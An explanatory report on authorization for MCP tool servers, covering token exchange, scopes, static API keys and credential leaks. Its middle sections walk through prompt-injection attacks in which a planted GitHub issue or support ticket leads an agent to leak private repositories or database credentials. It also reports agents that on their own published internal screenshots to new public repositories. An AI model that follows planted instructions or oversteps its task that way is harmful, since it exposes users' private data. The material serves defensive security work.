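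The request can contain two tokens. The subject token identifies the user for whom the server is acting, and the optional actor token identifies the program that will do the acting. In the payroll example, an exchange could go like this:

1. At 10:05 Maria's client calls the salary tool and attaches her access token for the tool server. The tool server checks the token's signature, audience and expiry.
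2. The tool server contacts the authorization server, login.example, and proves its own identity with its client identifier and secret. It sends the fields listed in the next table.
3. The authorization server validates both tokens and decides whether this tool server may act for Maria at the payroll service. Her token can help with the decision if it contains a `may_act` field, which names a party that is allowed to act for her.
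4. The authorization server issues a new token for the payroll service, valid for one minute.
5. The tool server calls the payroll service with the new token. The payroll service reads Maria's name in it and returns only her salary.

| Field in the request | Value |
|---|---|
| `grant_type` | The standard's fixed name for token exchange |
| `subject_token` | Maria's token for the tool server |
| `subject_token_type` | Access token |
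| `actor_token` | A token that identifies the tool server |
| `actor_token_type` | Access token |
| `resource` | https://payroll.example/api |
| `scope` | salaries.read |

The two tokens that act for Maria then contain the following:

| Field | Token from Maria's client | Token for the payroll service |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer (`iss`) | login.example | login.example |
| Audience (`aud`) | hr-tools.example | payroll.example |
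| User (`sub`) | maria | maria |
| Actor (`act`) | None | hr-tools.example |
| Scope (`scope`) | hr.read | salaries.read |
| Expiry (`exp`) | 10:30 | 10:06 |

The scope salaries.read allows the tool server to use the salary function, but the payroll service still decides whose salaries Maria may see. When Tom makes the same request, the exchange differs only in the name, and he gets the full list.

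Unlike passthrough, the exchange sends Maria's original token only to the authorization server that issued it.

The standard calls it delegation when the token includes the actor field and impersonation when it doesn't. If the tool server leaves out the actor token, the new token names only Maria, and the payroll service can't distinguish the server's calls from her own. Her access limits apply either way, but with the actor field, the payroll service can log that the tool server acted for her and treat such calls more strictly, for example by refusing changes to bank details. The authorization server decides whether to issue a token with both names, so a tool server that requests one may not get it.

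When one program calls another, actor fields can nest, with the latest actor outermost. A service that receives such a token may consider only the user and the latest actor when deciding whether to allow the request. The standard treats earlier actors as "informational", so a service can see that a request passed through an unfamiliar agent but should not refuse it for that reason. This is a limitation for agents that hand tasks to other agents, and it is consistent with the finding by Otsuka and colleagues that OAuth handles a single hop of delegation much better than a chain. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, an early proposal to OAuth's standards group, McGuinness (2026) argues that existing standards also lack a consistent way to describe actors across token types.

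The standard permits exchanges without client authentication, but then anyone who steals Maria's token can exchange it for more tokens. The authorization server should therefore require the tool server to authenticate. The exchange also creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one, so cancelling the old one doesn't necessarily cancel the new one. Giving the new token a lifetime of one minute, as in the standard's example, limits how long it can be used after the old one is cancelled.

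The largest obstacle arises when an outside company runs the payroll service with its own authorization server, because login.example can't issue tokens for that service. The outside authorization server would have to accept a token from login.example as proof of who Maria is, and many providers don't offer this.

### Enterprise-managed authorization

At a large employer, hundreds of employees may each have to approve dozens of tool servers. InfoQ (2026) reports that repeated authorization prompts have been a major complaint in companies that use MCP. Administrators also have no single place to see or revoke employees' approvals.

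Enterprise-managed authorization moves the decision to the company's identity provider, the system through which employees already log in to their work applications. Carleton (2026), in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, announced on 18 June that this MCP extension was stable and that Anthropic, Microsoft and Okta were among its adopters. Descope describes the sequence:

1. Maria logs in to her agent application through the identity provider.
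2. When the application needs a tool server, it asks the identity provider for access instead of sending Maria to a consent screen.
3. The identity provider applies the administrator's policy and, if the policy allows the connection, signs a short-lived statement.
4. The tool server's authorization server verifies the statement and issues an ordinary access token for Maria.

The statement is called an Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant and is defined in a draft standard that extends token exchange. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Identity assertion*, it certifies that this user may reach this tool server through this client. Naming the client helps against the attack on OAuth proxy servers in which attackers connect their own client. An administrator would not have approved that client, so the identity provider would not sign a statement for it. The protection disappears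 if the tool server also accepts ordinary logins without a proper consent screen.

The extension covers only the connection between the client and the tool server. It lets the server reliably identify Maria as the caller, but doesn't give it a credential for the payroll service. This may be enough if the same company runs the tool server and the upstream service, because the server can then apply the service's own rules to Maria directly. Any other tool server still needs either a service account or a delegated credential, and one that uses a service account can expose every salary to Maria even when her login works correctly.

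### When a service account is reasonable

Some calls don't come from a user. A job that compiles a report every night can't open a login page, a problem that *MCP's Identity Crisis* also raised. A delegated credential can cover such work, since Jones and colleagues allow an exchange to return a refresh token for use when the user is absent. But the job then depends on one employee's account and may stop when that person leaves. If the report belongs to the company and not to any employee, an account for the job reflects that ownership more accurately.

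A server also does some work on its own behalf, as Hardy's compiler did when it wrote to its statistics file. The July 2026 revision deprecated a feature that lets tool servers use the client's language model. The feature still works, but servers are meant to replace it by calling a model provider directly, and they would naturally use their own credentials for those calls.

There are also practical reasons to use a service account. Some upstream services, such as older databases, don't support OAuth and offer only a password or a key. With a service account, users don't each have to log in, and the operator has only one credential to renew. For data that every caller may see, such as a company's holiday calendar, separate credentials add work without protecting anything.

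As the holiday calendar example suggests, a service account is safest when it can reach only what every caller is entitled to see. The confused deputy condition requires a resource that the server may access and the user may not. With such an account, no such resource exists, so a forgotten check does no harm. An operator with several groups of users can run a separate server for each, with an account limited to what everyone in that group may see. In the payroll example, Tom's department would get its own server, and the account behind Maria's server would have no access to salaries.

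When callers need different access through the same account, the tool server has to do the access checks that the upstream service would otherwise do. It must authenticate every caller and take the user's identity from the verified token, never from an argument that the language model filled in. Before each call, it must check that the user is allowed to access the particular record, and refuse if it can't decide. These checks are needed even for tools that the server hides from a user. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities*, a training course for security testers, points out that a tool server accepts requests from any client, so a user can call a tool that the server hasn't shown them.

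The server's copy of the rules must also stay current. If Tom moves to another department and the payroll service withdraws his access, a server with a service account will keep returning salaries to him until someone updates that copy. A delegated credential avoids this because the payroll service applies its current rules to every call.

The upstream log will attribute every action to the server or, if the server uses a personal access token, to the employee who created it. The operator therefore needs a second log that records which user prompted each call. Without it, an investigator who finds a suspicious deletion can't tell which user asked for it.

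### Many tokens in one place

For data that differs between users, delegated credentials are the better default, because the upstream service then protects users from one another even when the tool server's developer forgets a check. They offer much less protection against someone who takes over the server. A server for 500 employees and four upstream services may hold 2,000 tokens with separate logins, compared with four credentials with service accounts. Many of those 2,000 would be refresh tokens, which stay useful for a long time.

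Storing fewer credentials isn't necessarily safer. A stolen service account exposes everything that account can reach, which may include data about employees who have never used the server. Theft of the 2,000 user tokens exposes only the accounts that people connected, but those may include private mailboxes that no sensible operator would let a service account access.

Token exchange leaves less to steal, because the server can request a token when a call arrives and discard it a minute later. An intruder who copies the server's storage would find few or no user tokens. But one who stays on the running server can use its client secret to exchange each user's token as it comes in.

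## What can go wrong when permissions are broader than the task?

A delegated credential keeps Maria's agent out of Tom's records, but the agent can still reach everything Maria can, and most tasks need only a small part of that. A thief who copies the credential gets every permission it carries, including those the agent never used. An attacker without the credential can also mislead the agent into using those permissions, for example by planting instructions in a document it will read.

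A short token lifetime limits how long a thief can use a stolen token, but it does little against a misled agent, which already holds the token and can use it immediately. Narrower permissions help in both cases.

### Why tool servers request so much

Upstream services often define broad scopes. According to GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps*, the `repo` scope lets an application read and write code in all the public and private repositories that the user can access. No scope on the list lets an application read private code without also letting it change that code, and none is limited to a single repository. A tool server that uses these scopes to summarise private code must therefore request write access as well.

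GitHub (2022) introduced fine-grained personal access tokens, which a user can limit to chosen repositories and permissions. The older "classic" tokens reach every repository the user can access and may never expire. GitHub still supports the classic tokens, and according to its *Managing your personal access tokens*, fine-grained tokens don't yet cover every feature.

Developers also want to avoid interrupting users. A server that requests everything at the first login needs only one consent screen. The Model Context Protocol guidance lists this bundling among common mistakes and warns that users may abandon a login when they see a long list of permissions.

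A general-purpose client may request more permissions than a task needs because it has no way to determine which ones an unfamiliar server's tools require. Under the July 2026 rules of the Model Context Protocol, the client first looks for scopes in the server's reply to its initial request. If the reply contains none, the client requests every scope in `scopes_supported`, a list that the server publishes. This list should contain only the minimum for basic use. If a developer includes every scope, all clients that rely on the list will request full access.

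### One public repository, one broad token

Suppose Maria asks her agent to summarise the open issues (bug reports and requests) in her public repository, maria/game. The tool server holds a GitHub token for her with the scope `repo`. The task requires only reading from maria/game, but the token also lets the server read her private repository, maria/payroll, and change both. An operator could narrow it in three ways:

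| Restriction | What it prevents | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| By action: read only | Changing code, or posting private text in a public repository | Reading maria/payroll and leaking it through another tool, such as email |
| By resource: maria/game only | Reading or changing maria/payroll | Changing or posting in maria/game |
| By time: until the summary is finished | Using a copied token the next day, or misusing the permission in a later task | Any misuse during the task |

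GitHub's coarse scopes are good enough for this task. A token with no scope gives read-only access to public information, so the agent could summarise the issues but not open maria/payroll. If Maria wanted a summary of maria/payroll instead, the narrowest OAuth scope that would work is `repo`. For narrower access, she would need a fine-grained token or a GitHub App, a type of integration with finer permissions.

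### A public issue that exposed private repositories

The security company Invariant Labs demonstrated what a misled agent can do with a broad token. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) used demonstration repositories and GitHub's official tool server:

1. A user connected the Claude Desktop application to a GitHub account with one public repository, a Pacman game, and several private ones.
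2. The attacker opened an issue on the game, as anyone with a GitHub account can. It complained that the author was not well known and asked for a chapter about the author, based on the README files of all the author's repositories.
3. The user asked the agent, which ran on Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues.
4. The agent read the attacker's issue, collected information from the private repositories, and put it in a pull request (a proposed code change) on the public one. Anyone could then read the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

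Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default. Invariant Labs points out that many users switch to "Always Allow" and stop watching.

heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the agent could reach private information because the server acted through the user's account. The attack didn't need a bug in the tool server. Every login check in the earlier sections would have passed, because the token was genuine and belonged to the owner of all the repositories, who was allowed to read and write in each.

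None of those checks covers why the agent made the call. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* defines two properties that the attack violates. Source authorization requires an agent's instructions to come from an authenticated source, and here they came from a stranger's issue. Action alignment requires each action to serve the user's task, and publishing a salary doesn't help review issues. An access token records neither property. GitHub might have received the same calls if the user had asked for a public biography drawn from private notes.

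GitHub's server provided all three parts of what Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, calls the "lethal trifecta" behind the attack: access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send data out.

### GitHub's response

GitHub (2025) first added secret scanning, which checks tool calls involving public repositories for credentials. It would catch an access key being added to a public pull request, but not a salary or a travel plan, because those don't look like credentials.

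In December, GitHub (2025) added two protections against hostile text. The server now removes invisible characters and hidden formatting from issues and pull requests by default. This stops instructions that a human reader can't see, but the issue in the Invariant demonstration was in plain English. The other protection is an optional lockdown mode that, in public repositories, shows the agent only text from people who have permission to change the code. It would probably have kept the attacker's issue away from the agent, but it would also hide genuine bug reports from strangers, which the user may want the agent to read.

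Lockdown mode later had its own flaw. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Github/Github-Mcp-Server package*, a shared server ran every user's lockdown checks with the credentials of the first user to log in. Huang and colleagues found the same reuse of one caller's authorization in other tool servers.

The same pattern appeared in 2026 in another GitHub product, Agentic Workflows, which runs AI agents on repositories. Levi's *GitLost* describes how an attacker without an account in an organization could post an issue in one of its public repositories and extract data from its private ones. *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* (Cross, 2026) reports that the agents had read access across the whole organization and posted the private data as public comments. Cross found no confirmed attack outside the demonstration.

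### A support ticket and a database role

Supabase hosts databases for application developers and publishes a tool server for them. In 2025 the security company General Analysis imagined a developer who uses Cursor, an AI code editor, to list the latest customer support tickets. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) quotes the setup, in which the tool server connected to the database under the role `service_role`. That role is exempt from row-level security, the rules that decide which rows each user may see. The database held both the tickets and a table of integration tokens, which are credentials for other services.

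An attacker could write a ticket containing instructions to read the token table and copy its contents into the support conversation. When the developer asked for the latest tickets, the agent would follow the instructions, and the attacker would read the credentials in the reply. The developer was entitled to see both tables, but the agent didn't need access to the token table or write permission to list tickets.

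Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) accepted that connecting an agent to a live database without further safeguards risks a leak. It disputed that MCP bypasses row-level security, saying the rules stay fully enforced, but acknowledged that the server in this case ran with higher privilege. The claim about enforcement is technically right, but the rules don't protect data from a role that is exempt from them. Supabase also said that no leak of customer data through MCP had been reported.

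The company had already wrapped query results in warnings not to follow commands inside them and experimented with classifiers that look for dangerous text. Both reduced the risk but did not remove it. The company's main advice now is to keep agents away from production data and give them development copies or anonymised records.

Supabase also recommends two settings that narrow access. With `read_only`, the server runs queries as a database user that can't write, so the agent couldn't have copied the credentials into the ticket. It could still have read them and revealed them through another tool. With `project_ref`, the server can reach only one project. This wouldn't have helped here because the tickets and the credentials were in the same project. A database role that could read only the ticket table would have stopped the attack at its first step.

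### A leak without an attacker

Broad permissions can also cause harm when nobody is trying to mislead the agent. In September 2026, Glow's *PixelLeak* reported that coding agents used by developers at over 300 organizations had exposed more than 13,000 internal images on GitHub. Heaton explains in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself* (2026) that developers had asked their agents to show reviewers screenshots of a change. GitHub's command-line program could not attach pictures to a pull request, so the agents created new public repositories, uploaded the images there and added links.

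A credential that couldn't create public repositories would have prevented this. The agents would have had to report that they couldn't attach the pictures, which is a much smaller problem than publishing customers' billing records. Filtering hostile text would not have helped, because the incident didn't involve any.

### Requesting permissions when they are needed

The Model Context Protocol guidance recommends a progressive model, in which a client starts with a small scope and requests more when a task requires it. Suppose that the tool server for Maria's repositories defines two scopes of its own, code.read and code.write:

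1. Maria's client calls the server without a token. The server refuses and names code.read as the required scope.
2. The client requests only code.read. Maria approves, and the agent reads the issues.
3. The agent tries to open a pull request. The server replies with HTTP status 403 and the error `insufficient_scope`, and names code.write.
4. The client adds code.write to the scopes it requested earlier and sends Maria to the authorization server to approve a new token.
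5. If she approves, the client repeats the call. If she refuses, it should remember the refusal and not keep asking.

In the Invariant attack, step 4 would have given the user a chance to notice that something was wrong, because reviewing issues shouldn't require permission to write. But the user gets that chance only once, because the client must combine the old and new scopes so that the new token still works for everything the old one did. The Agentic AI Foundation presents this as support for long-running tasks, but it also means that permissions accumulate. If Maria approved code.write last week for a different task, her client may already hold it when the hostile issue arrives.

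The specification lets a server choose which scopes to require based on a call's arguments. A tool server could therefore require a separate scope for private repositories, even if its own upstream token covers all of them. Anyone who stole the client's token or misled the agent would then get less access. An intruder on the tool server would still get the broad upstream token.

GitHub now uses challenges of this kind in its remote tool server. According to GitHub (2026), the server requests further scopes on demand from users who log in with OAuth. For a classic personal token, it only hides the tools that the token can't use, which prevents failed calls but leaves the token's permissions unchanged.

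### Checks on the individual call

According to the Model Context Protocol guidance, it is a mistake for a server to rely on the scopes in a token without further checks. A token with the code.write scope shows only that the user allowed writing in general, so the server must still decide whether that user may make a particular change to a particular repository.

*MCP Auth vs Tool-Call Authorization After the 2026-07-28 Spec*, from a company that sells authorization software, recommends checking each sensitive call with a separate policy service. The service could consider the user's role, the target, the time of day and recent unusual behaviour before it allows a tool such as `delete_customer` to run. The July 2026 revision makes this easier because clients now put the tool's name in a request header, where a gateway can read it without opening the message. But the gateway still has to look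 at the arguments to distinguish reading a file in maria/game from reading one in maria/payroll, because both use the same tool.

Even checking the arguments against Maria's rights would not have stopped the Invariant attack, since she may read all her own repositories. Invariant Labs instead propose limiting an agent to one repository per session, so once it has read the public issues, any call to a private repository fails. The rule is simple and doesn't depend on recognising hostile text, but it blocks every legitimate task that involves two repositories.

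### Authorising a task instead of a tool

Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond OAuth* that refining scopes cannot solve the problem. A scope permits an operator, such as "transfer money", but a user's task implies an operation, which is an operator with its arguments, such as "transfer $100 to Bob". A scope with a $500 limit would still let the agent pay $499 to someone else. And if the task is to pay a quarter of a bill, nobody knows the amount when the user gives consent.

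Their proposed system, PAuth, treats the text of the task as the authorization. The paper's main example is a user who asks an agent to check a Citi credit card and, if the balance is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from a Chase account. PAuth handles the task as follows:

1. The user signs the task text, and the agent's software sends it to the tool servers of both banks. The agent can't alter the text without breaking the signature.
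2. A language model at each server translates the text into a short program in a restricted form of Python. The model receives the task and descriptions of the tools, but no web pages or messages in which an attacker could have planted instructions.
3. Ordinary code extracts the parts of the program that determine the server's own call. The result, an "NL slice", is a formula for the call the server should expect. If b is the Citi balance, Chase expects a transfer of b/4 to Citi, on condition that b > 1000.
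4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in an "envelope", which contains the value and a record of the call that produced it, and which Citi signs.
5. The agent asks Chase to transfer $300 and attaches the envelope. Chase verifies Citi's signature, confirms that 1,200 is more than 1,000, calculates 1,200/4 = 300, and compares the amount and recipient with the request. Everything matches, so Chase makes the payment.

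If hostile text leads the agent to request $301, or a payment to someone else, the call doesn't match and Chase asks the user about that payment. The language model plays no part in this check. In the Invariant attack, a task that named one public repository would have produced a slice for reading that repository's issues. The calls to read private files and open a pull request would each have needed the user's approval.

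### What the PAuth evaluation measured

The researchers tested 100 tasks in banking, messaging, office work, travel and shopping. Most came from AgentDojo, a test set for attacks on agents. For each task, they also wrote tool calls that departed from it by changing an amount or recipient, using an unrelated tool or skipping a condition.

| Wording of the tasks | Tasks that ran without a prompt | Departing calls that PAuth stopped |
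|---|---|---|
| Original | 71 of 100 | 634 of 634 |
| Rewritten to state every detail | 100 of 100 | 634 of 634 |

The other 29 original tasks left something out, such as the time of a reminder, or referred the agent to a file or message for the details. Translating a task cost between $0.002 and $0.038 on average, depending on the model, and each server has to do its own translation.

The figures for departing calls are less impressive than they look. "Stopped" means the server asked the user, and the study had no users who might have clicked "approve". Once a slice is correct, exact comparison catches any call that differs from it, so the experiment mainly tests whether a language model can translate clear instructions. All four models did this correctly on every task they saw, although three saw only part of the set.

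Real instructions are often less clear, and a slice encodes only one reading of them. In one of the paper's tasks, the user wants to refund 10.00 "that I just got from my friend". The published slice sends 10.00 to whoever made the first matching payment in the recent transactions, without checking that this person is the friend. Sharma and colleagues treat ambiguity as a separate problem and suggest that the agent read its interpretation back to the user before starting.

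Text that a language model writes during the task is a harder problem for PAuth. A server can't predict this text, so PAuth always asks the user to approve it. Agents commonly write emails, code and public comments, and this work would trigger frequent approval prompts. The servers also have to see the user's task, which may reveal more than the calls alone would. PAuth doesn't stop an agent from replaying an approved call in another session, so servers must prevent that themselves.

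### Tasks that need private data and a way out

Finer permissions require more of the user's attention. In the PAuth test set, 44 tasks needed at least three tool calls and 26 needed at least five. A user who had to confirm each call would soon be approving transfers and file names without reading them. Supabase recommends manual approval but warns of this fatigue, which users usually avoid by choosing "Always Allow". PAuth avoids many of these prompts when a task is precise. A progressive scope model avoids them by requiring approval once for each type of operation, but it can't distinguish one use of that operation from another.

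Some tasks also require the combination of permissions that makes a leak possible. An agent that answers support tickets must read customer records and write replies that customers can see. The operator can't remove either permission, but can limit the agent to reading the records of the customer whose ticket it is handling. A hostile ticket would then expose only its author's own data.

That solution depends on a clear boundary between customers. Suppose Maria asks her agent to copy a bug fix from her private repository, maria/payroll, into her public one, maria/game. The agent needs to read the first and write to the second. Even a token limited to those two permissions would let it publish a password from the next line of the same file.

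## Why do tool servers still run on long-lived API keys?

Narrow scopes and short lifetimes depend on an authorization server that issues tokens for a particular login. Many tool servers skip that login and call upstream services with a static API key, a secret that a user copies from the service's settings page and that stays valid until someone revokes it.

The Model Context Protocol permits long-lived API keys. Its authorization rules are optional, and local servers should take their credentials from the environment. The credential rule covers only the connection between client and server, where a login would add little because the agent application starts the server itself. A local server could still open a browser and run an OAuth login for the upstream service, but most developers choose an API key.

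### One key and its copies

Suppose Maria wants the agent in her code editor to work with a code host. The setup instructions tell her to create a key and add an entry to a file called mcp.json. In the format described in Cursor's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, the editor's documentation, the entry would look like this:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "code-host": {
      "command": "npx",
      "args": ["-y", "code-host-server"],
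      "env": {
        "API_KEY": "paste-your-key-here"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The `command` and `args` lines tell the editor how to start the server. The `env` block lists environment variables, named values that a program receives when it starts. Once Maria pastes in her key, copies can appear in several places:

- **The file:** mcp.json contains the key as plain text.
- **The running server:** the editor puts the key in the server's environment, and any program that the server starts normally inherits it.
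- **Backups:** a backup tool may copy the file to cloud storage.
- **Logs and the model's context:** the server may print the key while its developer is looking for a bug, or include it in an error message that goes back to the language model.
- **A public repository:** Cursor also reads a configuration file from the project folder, and Maria may publish that file with her code.

Some instructions put the key in a command instead. Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, Claude Code, gives an example command that adds a server and contains a bearer token. The terminal's history usually keeps such a command, including the token.

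GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked secrets, studied how widely such copies spread using data from the Shai-Hulud 2 attack, in which malicious software packages searched developers' machines for credentials (*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, 2026). On the 6,943 affected machines, each secret that still worked appeared in about eight places on average. The data covers all kinds of secrets, and 59% of the machines were automated build systems, so the average for MCP keys on personal computers could differ. Still, if someone in Maria's position deletes a key from mcp.json, other copies probably remain.

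### Files that other programs could read

*Insecure credential storage plagues MCP*, an April 2025 report by the security company Trail of Bits, describes how official tool servers for Google Maps, GitLab and the Postgres database took keys from command-line arguments or environment variables. These often came from the agent application's configuration file. On macOS, the permissions on Claude Desktop's configuration file let any user account read it.

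Other users typed their keys into the chat, and the language model passed them to the server. A program called Superargs was designed to work this way. Any malicious tool server that could see the conversation could steal the key. The code editors Cursor and Windsurf also saved conversations in log files with the same open permissions.

A community-built server for the design service Figma had both problems. It accepted a token through a tool call, then saved it in a file that other accounts could read and, on some machines, change. An attacker who could change the file could replace Maria's token with one for the attacker's own Figma account. Her agent would then save confidential designs to the attacker's account.

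Open permissions matter most on shared computers, and even there another user needs access to the file's folder. On Maria's own laptop, malware would normally run under her account and could read the file even if its permissions excluded everyone else. Trail of Bits therefore treats tighter permissions as a last resort and recommends OAuth or the operating system's encrypted credential store.

Claude Desktop has since added support for packaged extensions, whose developers can mark a setting as sensitive. According to Anthropic's support pages, the application then encrypts the value with Keychain on macOS or Credential Manager on Windows. This protection doesn't cover keys that a user pastes into the older configuration file. *A sequel to our MCP security deep-dive*, from the security company Cyata, also reported that one installed extension could obtain the secrets of all the others.

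Cursor's documentation now advises users never to hardcode secrets. A configuration file can contain a reference such as `${env:API_KEY}`, which the editor replaces with a value from the user's environment, so colleagues can share the file without sharing a key. The editor also supports OAuth for remote servers from providers such as Figma. But the first sample entries on the documentation page still show a key written directly into the file.

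### How many servers depend on static keys?

The most widely quoted estimate comes from Skverer (2025), in *State of MCP Server Security 2025*. Skverer works for Astrix, which sells credential security and released a tool for storing MCP secrets along with the survey. The team downloaded the README files (the introductory documentation) of 5,205 GitHub repositories and had a language model classify them. About 30% turned out not to be real tool servers. The rest divided as follows:

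| Credential described in the README | Share of servers |
|---|---|
| Static API key or access token | 53% |
| OAuth | 8.5% |
| A credential whose type the model couldn't identify | 26.4% |
| None | About 12% |

In an October 2025 survey, about 86% of servers with an identified credential type used static credentials. The team searched for popular projects first, so obscure servers may differ. The model used to classify servers read only their instructions, not their code, so a server that supported both static keys and OAuth could count as static if its README described only the key. OAuth may also be more common now than when the survey was done.

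In *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials*, Oliveira and Fiser examined the code and documentation of 19,402 servers for the security company Trend Micro. They found that 9,294 (48%) recommended putting credentials in a .env file, a text file of settings that a program loads at startup. This figure doesn't measure how many keys have leaked. The usual alternative was a plain-text JSON file like Maria's, and Oliveira and Fiser object to both because each collects many secrets in one place. Developers routinely exclude .env files when they publish their code, which is an advantage, but attackers already search the internet for ones exposed by mistake.

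The Fudan University study found static tokens or keys on only 29% of live remote servers. That figure measures how clients log in to a server, whereas Skverer's figure mostly measures how servers authenticate to upstream services. A remote server can use OAuth for its own users and still call an upstream service with a static key.

### How many keys have leaked?

The available counts vary widely because researchers looked in different places. GitGuardian's *A look into the secrets of MCP* (April 2025) covers the code of servers listed on Smithery, a public registry, while its 2026 report covers users' configuration files on GitHub. Two academic studies, *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) and *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026), scanned servers' source code for unsafe handling of secrets.

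| Source | What it searched | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| GitGuardian, 2025 | 3,829 public server repositories | 202 with at least one secret (5.3%) |
| GitGuardian, 2026 | MCP configuration files published on GitHub during 2025 | 24,008 different secrets, of which 2,117 worked |
| Yan and colleagues | Code of 10,655 servers | 293 with a hardcoded secret (2.7%) and 1,110 that print or log secrets (10.4%) |
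| Kraishan | Code of 14,353 servers in the official registry, August 2026 | 99 flagged for insecure handling of secrets (0.7%), or about 0.26% after correction |

The 24,008 secrets are the best evidence about files like Maria's, but GitGuardian doesn't report how many files it scanned, so we can't calculate how often such files contain a secret. These secrets are less than 0.1% of the 28.65 million new ones that GitGuardian found on public GitHub that year.

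GitGuardian tested secrets against the services they belong to, and 8.8% of those in MCP files worked when it found them. The true share may be higher because the company has no test for many kinds of secrets. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026), a web summary of the findings, lists Google API keys (19.2%) and PostgreSQL connection strings (14%) as the most common working secrets. A connection string can contain everything needed to log in to a database, including the password.

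The source-code studies measure a different risk, because a developer can publish clean code and still tell every user to paste a key into a file. Kraishan's scanner searched code for suspicious text patterns. A manual check confirmed only 16 of 42 flagged cases, which is why the corrected figure is so low. Yan's team traced how data moves through each program, and a manual check confirmed leaks in 192 of 200 flagged servers. The two studies also used different rules and sets of servers, and Kraishan warns that differences in results can reflect the scanners as much as the servers. GitGuardian's 2025 figure was close to the 4.6% it found across all public repositories, so tool server code doesn't seem unusually leaky.

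A leaked key can cost its owner money even when it exposes no private data. *MCP Does Not Stand for Misuse Cryptography Protocol* (2025) reports that a server for editing Excel files had what looked like a working key for Google's Gemini model in its code. Google charges for Gemini by usage, so anyone who copied a valid key could run up its owner's bill.

In Yan's results, printing a secret is much more common than hardcoding one. One server put a bearer token in a request header and wrote all its headers to a debug log. Chen, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, also attribute 73.5% of the vulnerabilities they found in agent skills to debug logging. Agent skills are packages of instructions and code that an agent loads for a task. Agent software often feeds a program's printed output to the language model, so a line of code that a developer added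 for testing can send a key to the model's provider.

### Why developers keep using them

Some upstream services only offer API keys. Others support OAuth, but it takes more work because each server needs its own code for logins and token storage, an objection raised in *MCP's Identity Crisis*. Some providers, including Figma and Linear, also require each redirect address to be registered in advance. With a static key, a local server for one user only has to read one environment variable.

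OAuth is even harder to use for unattended jobs. According to Cursor's documentation, if the server didn't issue a refresh token, a user must sign in again when the access token expires. A job running overnight would stop at that point. A program can use OAuth to log in as itself, but it normally needs a client secret, which is often another long-lived credential. This is still safer, because the program sends the secret only to the authorization server and uses short-lived tokens everywhere else.

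Developers also copy published examples. Skverer reports that almost all of the first sample servers for MCP used broad, permanent credentials, such as classic GitHub tokens and database passwords. The official examples later improved, but thousands of developers had already followed the earlier ones. GitGuardian found popular setup guides that still showed keys as command-line arguments or in the `env` block of a file that users might publish.

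Referring to a key stored elsewhere is safer than pasting it into a configuration file, but it doesn't always work. *Config interpolation ${env:NAME} not working in headers for remote MCP servers*, a bug report on Cursor's forum, describes the editor sending the text of the reference to the server instead of the key. In *Is there a way to retrieve secrets (i.e. GitHub PAT etc.pp.)*, a post on a Google forum, a user named Adrian asked how to avoid saving raw keys in the configuration of Google's Antigravity editor. Adrian already kept them in a password manager, but the editor didn't seem to support references. For a user with this problem, pasting the key is the quickest solution.

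Replacing a key can break whatever depends on it, which helps explain why keys last so long. Of the leaked secrets that GitGuardian confirmed as working in 2022, 64% still worked in January 2026.

### Safer places for a key

The main alternatives protect against different things:

| Method | What it helps prevent | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system keychain | Theft from configuration files and backups, and accidental publication | The key in the running server, and sometimes the keychain entry itself |
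| Secret manager (a central, encrypted store) | The same, and forgotten copies when someone changes the key | The key in the running server, and the credential that opens the store |
| Broker that adds the key to requests | Theft of the key through the server or the agent | Misuse of the upstream service through the broker, and the broker's own storage |
| OAuth | Long-term use of a stolen access token | Stored refresh tokens, and misuse while an access token is valid |

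Oliveira and Fiser built a keychain solution for a server that connects Claude Desktop to Jira, a project-management service:

1. The user saves the Jira key in the keychain with a short script.
2. The server's settings contain a placeholder where the key used to be.
3. Claude Desktop starts a second script in place of the server.
4. That script retrieves the key, puts it in an environment variable and starts the server.

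The server needs no changes, but it still receives the key and can expose it in a log or error message. Developers can build this protection in from the start. GitHub's command-line program, for example, stores its access token in the keychain by default.

Keychains also have trouble separating programs that run under the same account. Netwrix, another security vendor, says that the encrypted storage in Visual Studio Code protects secrets if someone copies the disk, but that a malicious extension can read what other extensions have stored. The flaw that Cyata reported in Claude Desktop had much the same effect.

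Astrix's tool works like the Jira script but gets the key from AWS Secrets Manager, Amazon's online service for storing secrets. This suits a company better than separate keychains on every laptop, because an administrator can change a key once and each server picks up the new one when it next starts. But the computer needs its own credential to access the service. If that credential is another static key in a text file, a thief who finds it can retrieve every secret that key has permission to read.

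A broker goes further by keeping the key away from the server. The server sends its request to the broker, which checks the destination, adds the key and forwards the request. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested a broker made by their own company, Corvic AI. Code in the company's sandbox, an isolated environment, successfully called GitHub without having the key. The researchers looked for the key in environment variables, likely files and the request as the code saw it, and did not find it. They also sent requests to three websites that repeat back whatever they receive, and none received the key.

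All 16 security checks passed, but the test was small and left out important cases such as redirects, which have caused MCP's official libraries to send keys to the wrong host. A second connection, to an economic database, failed because the broker put the key in a header when the service expected it in the URL. That failure exposed nothing, but a broker evidently has to be set up correctly for every service. On a personal computer, the broker also has to run under a separate account or outside the server's container. Otherwise, a malicious server might be able to read the key from the broker's storage.

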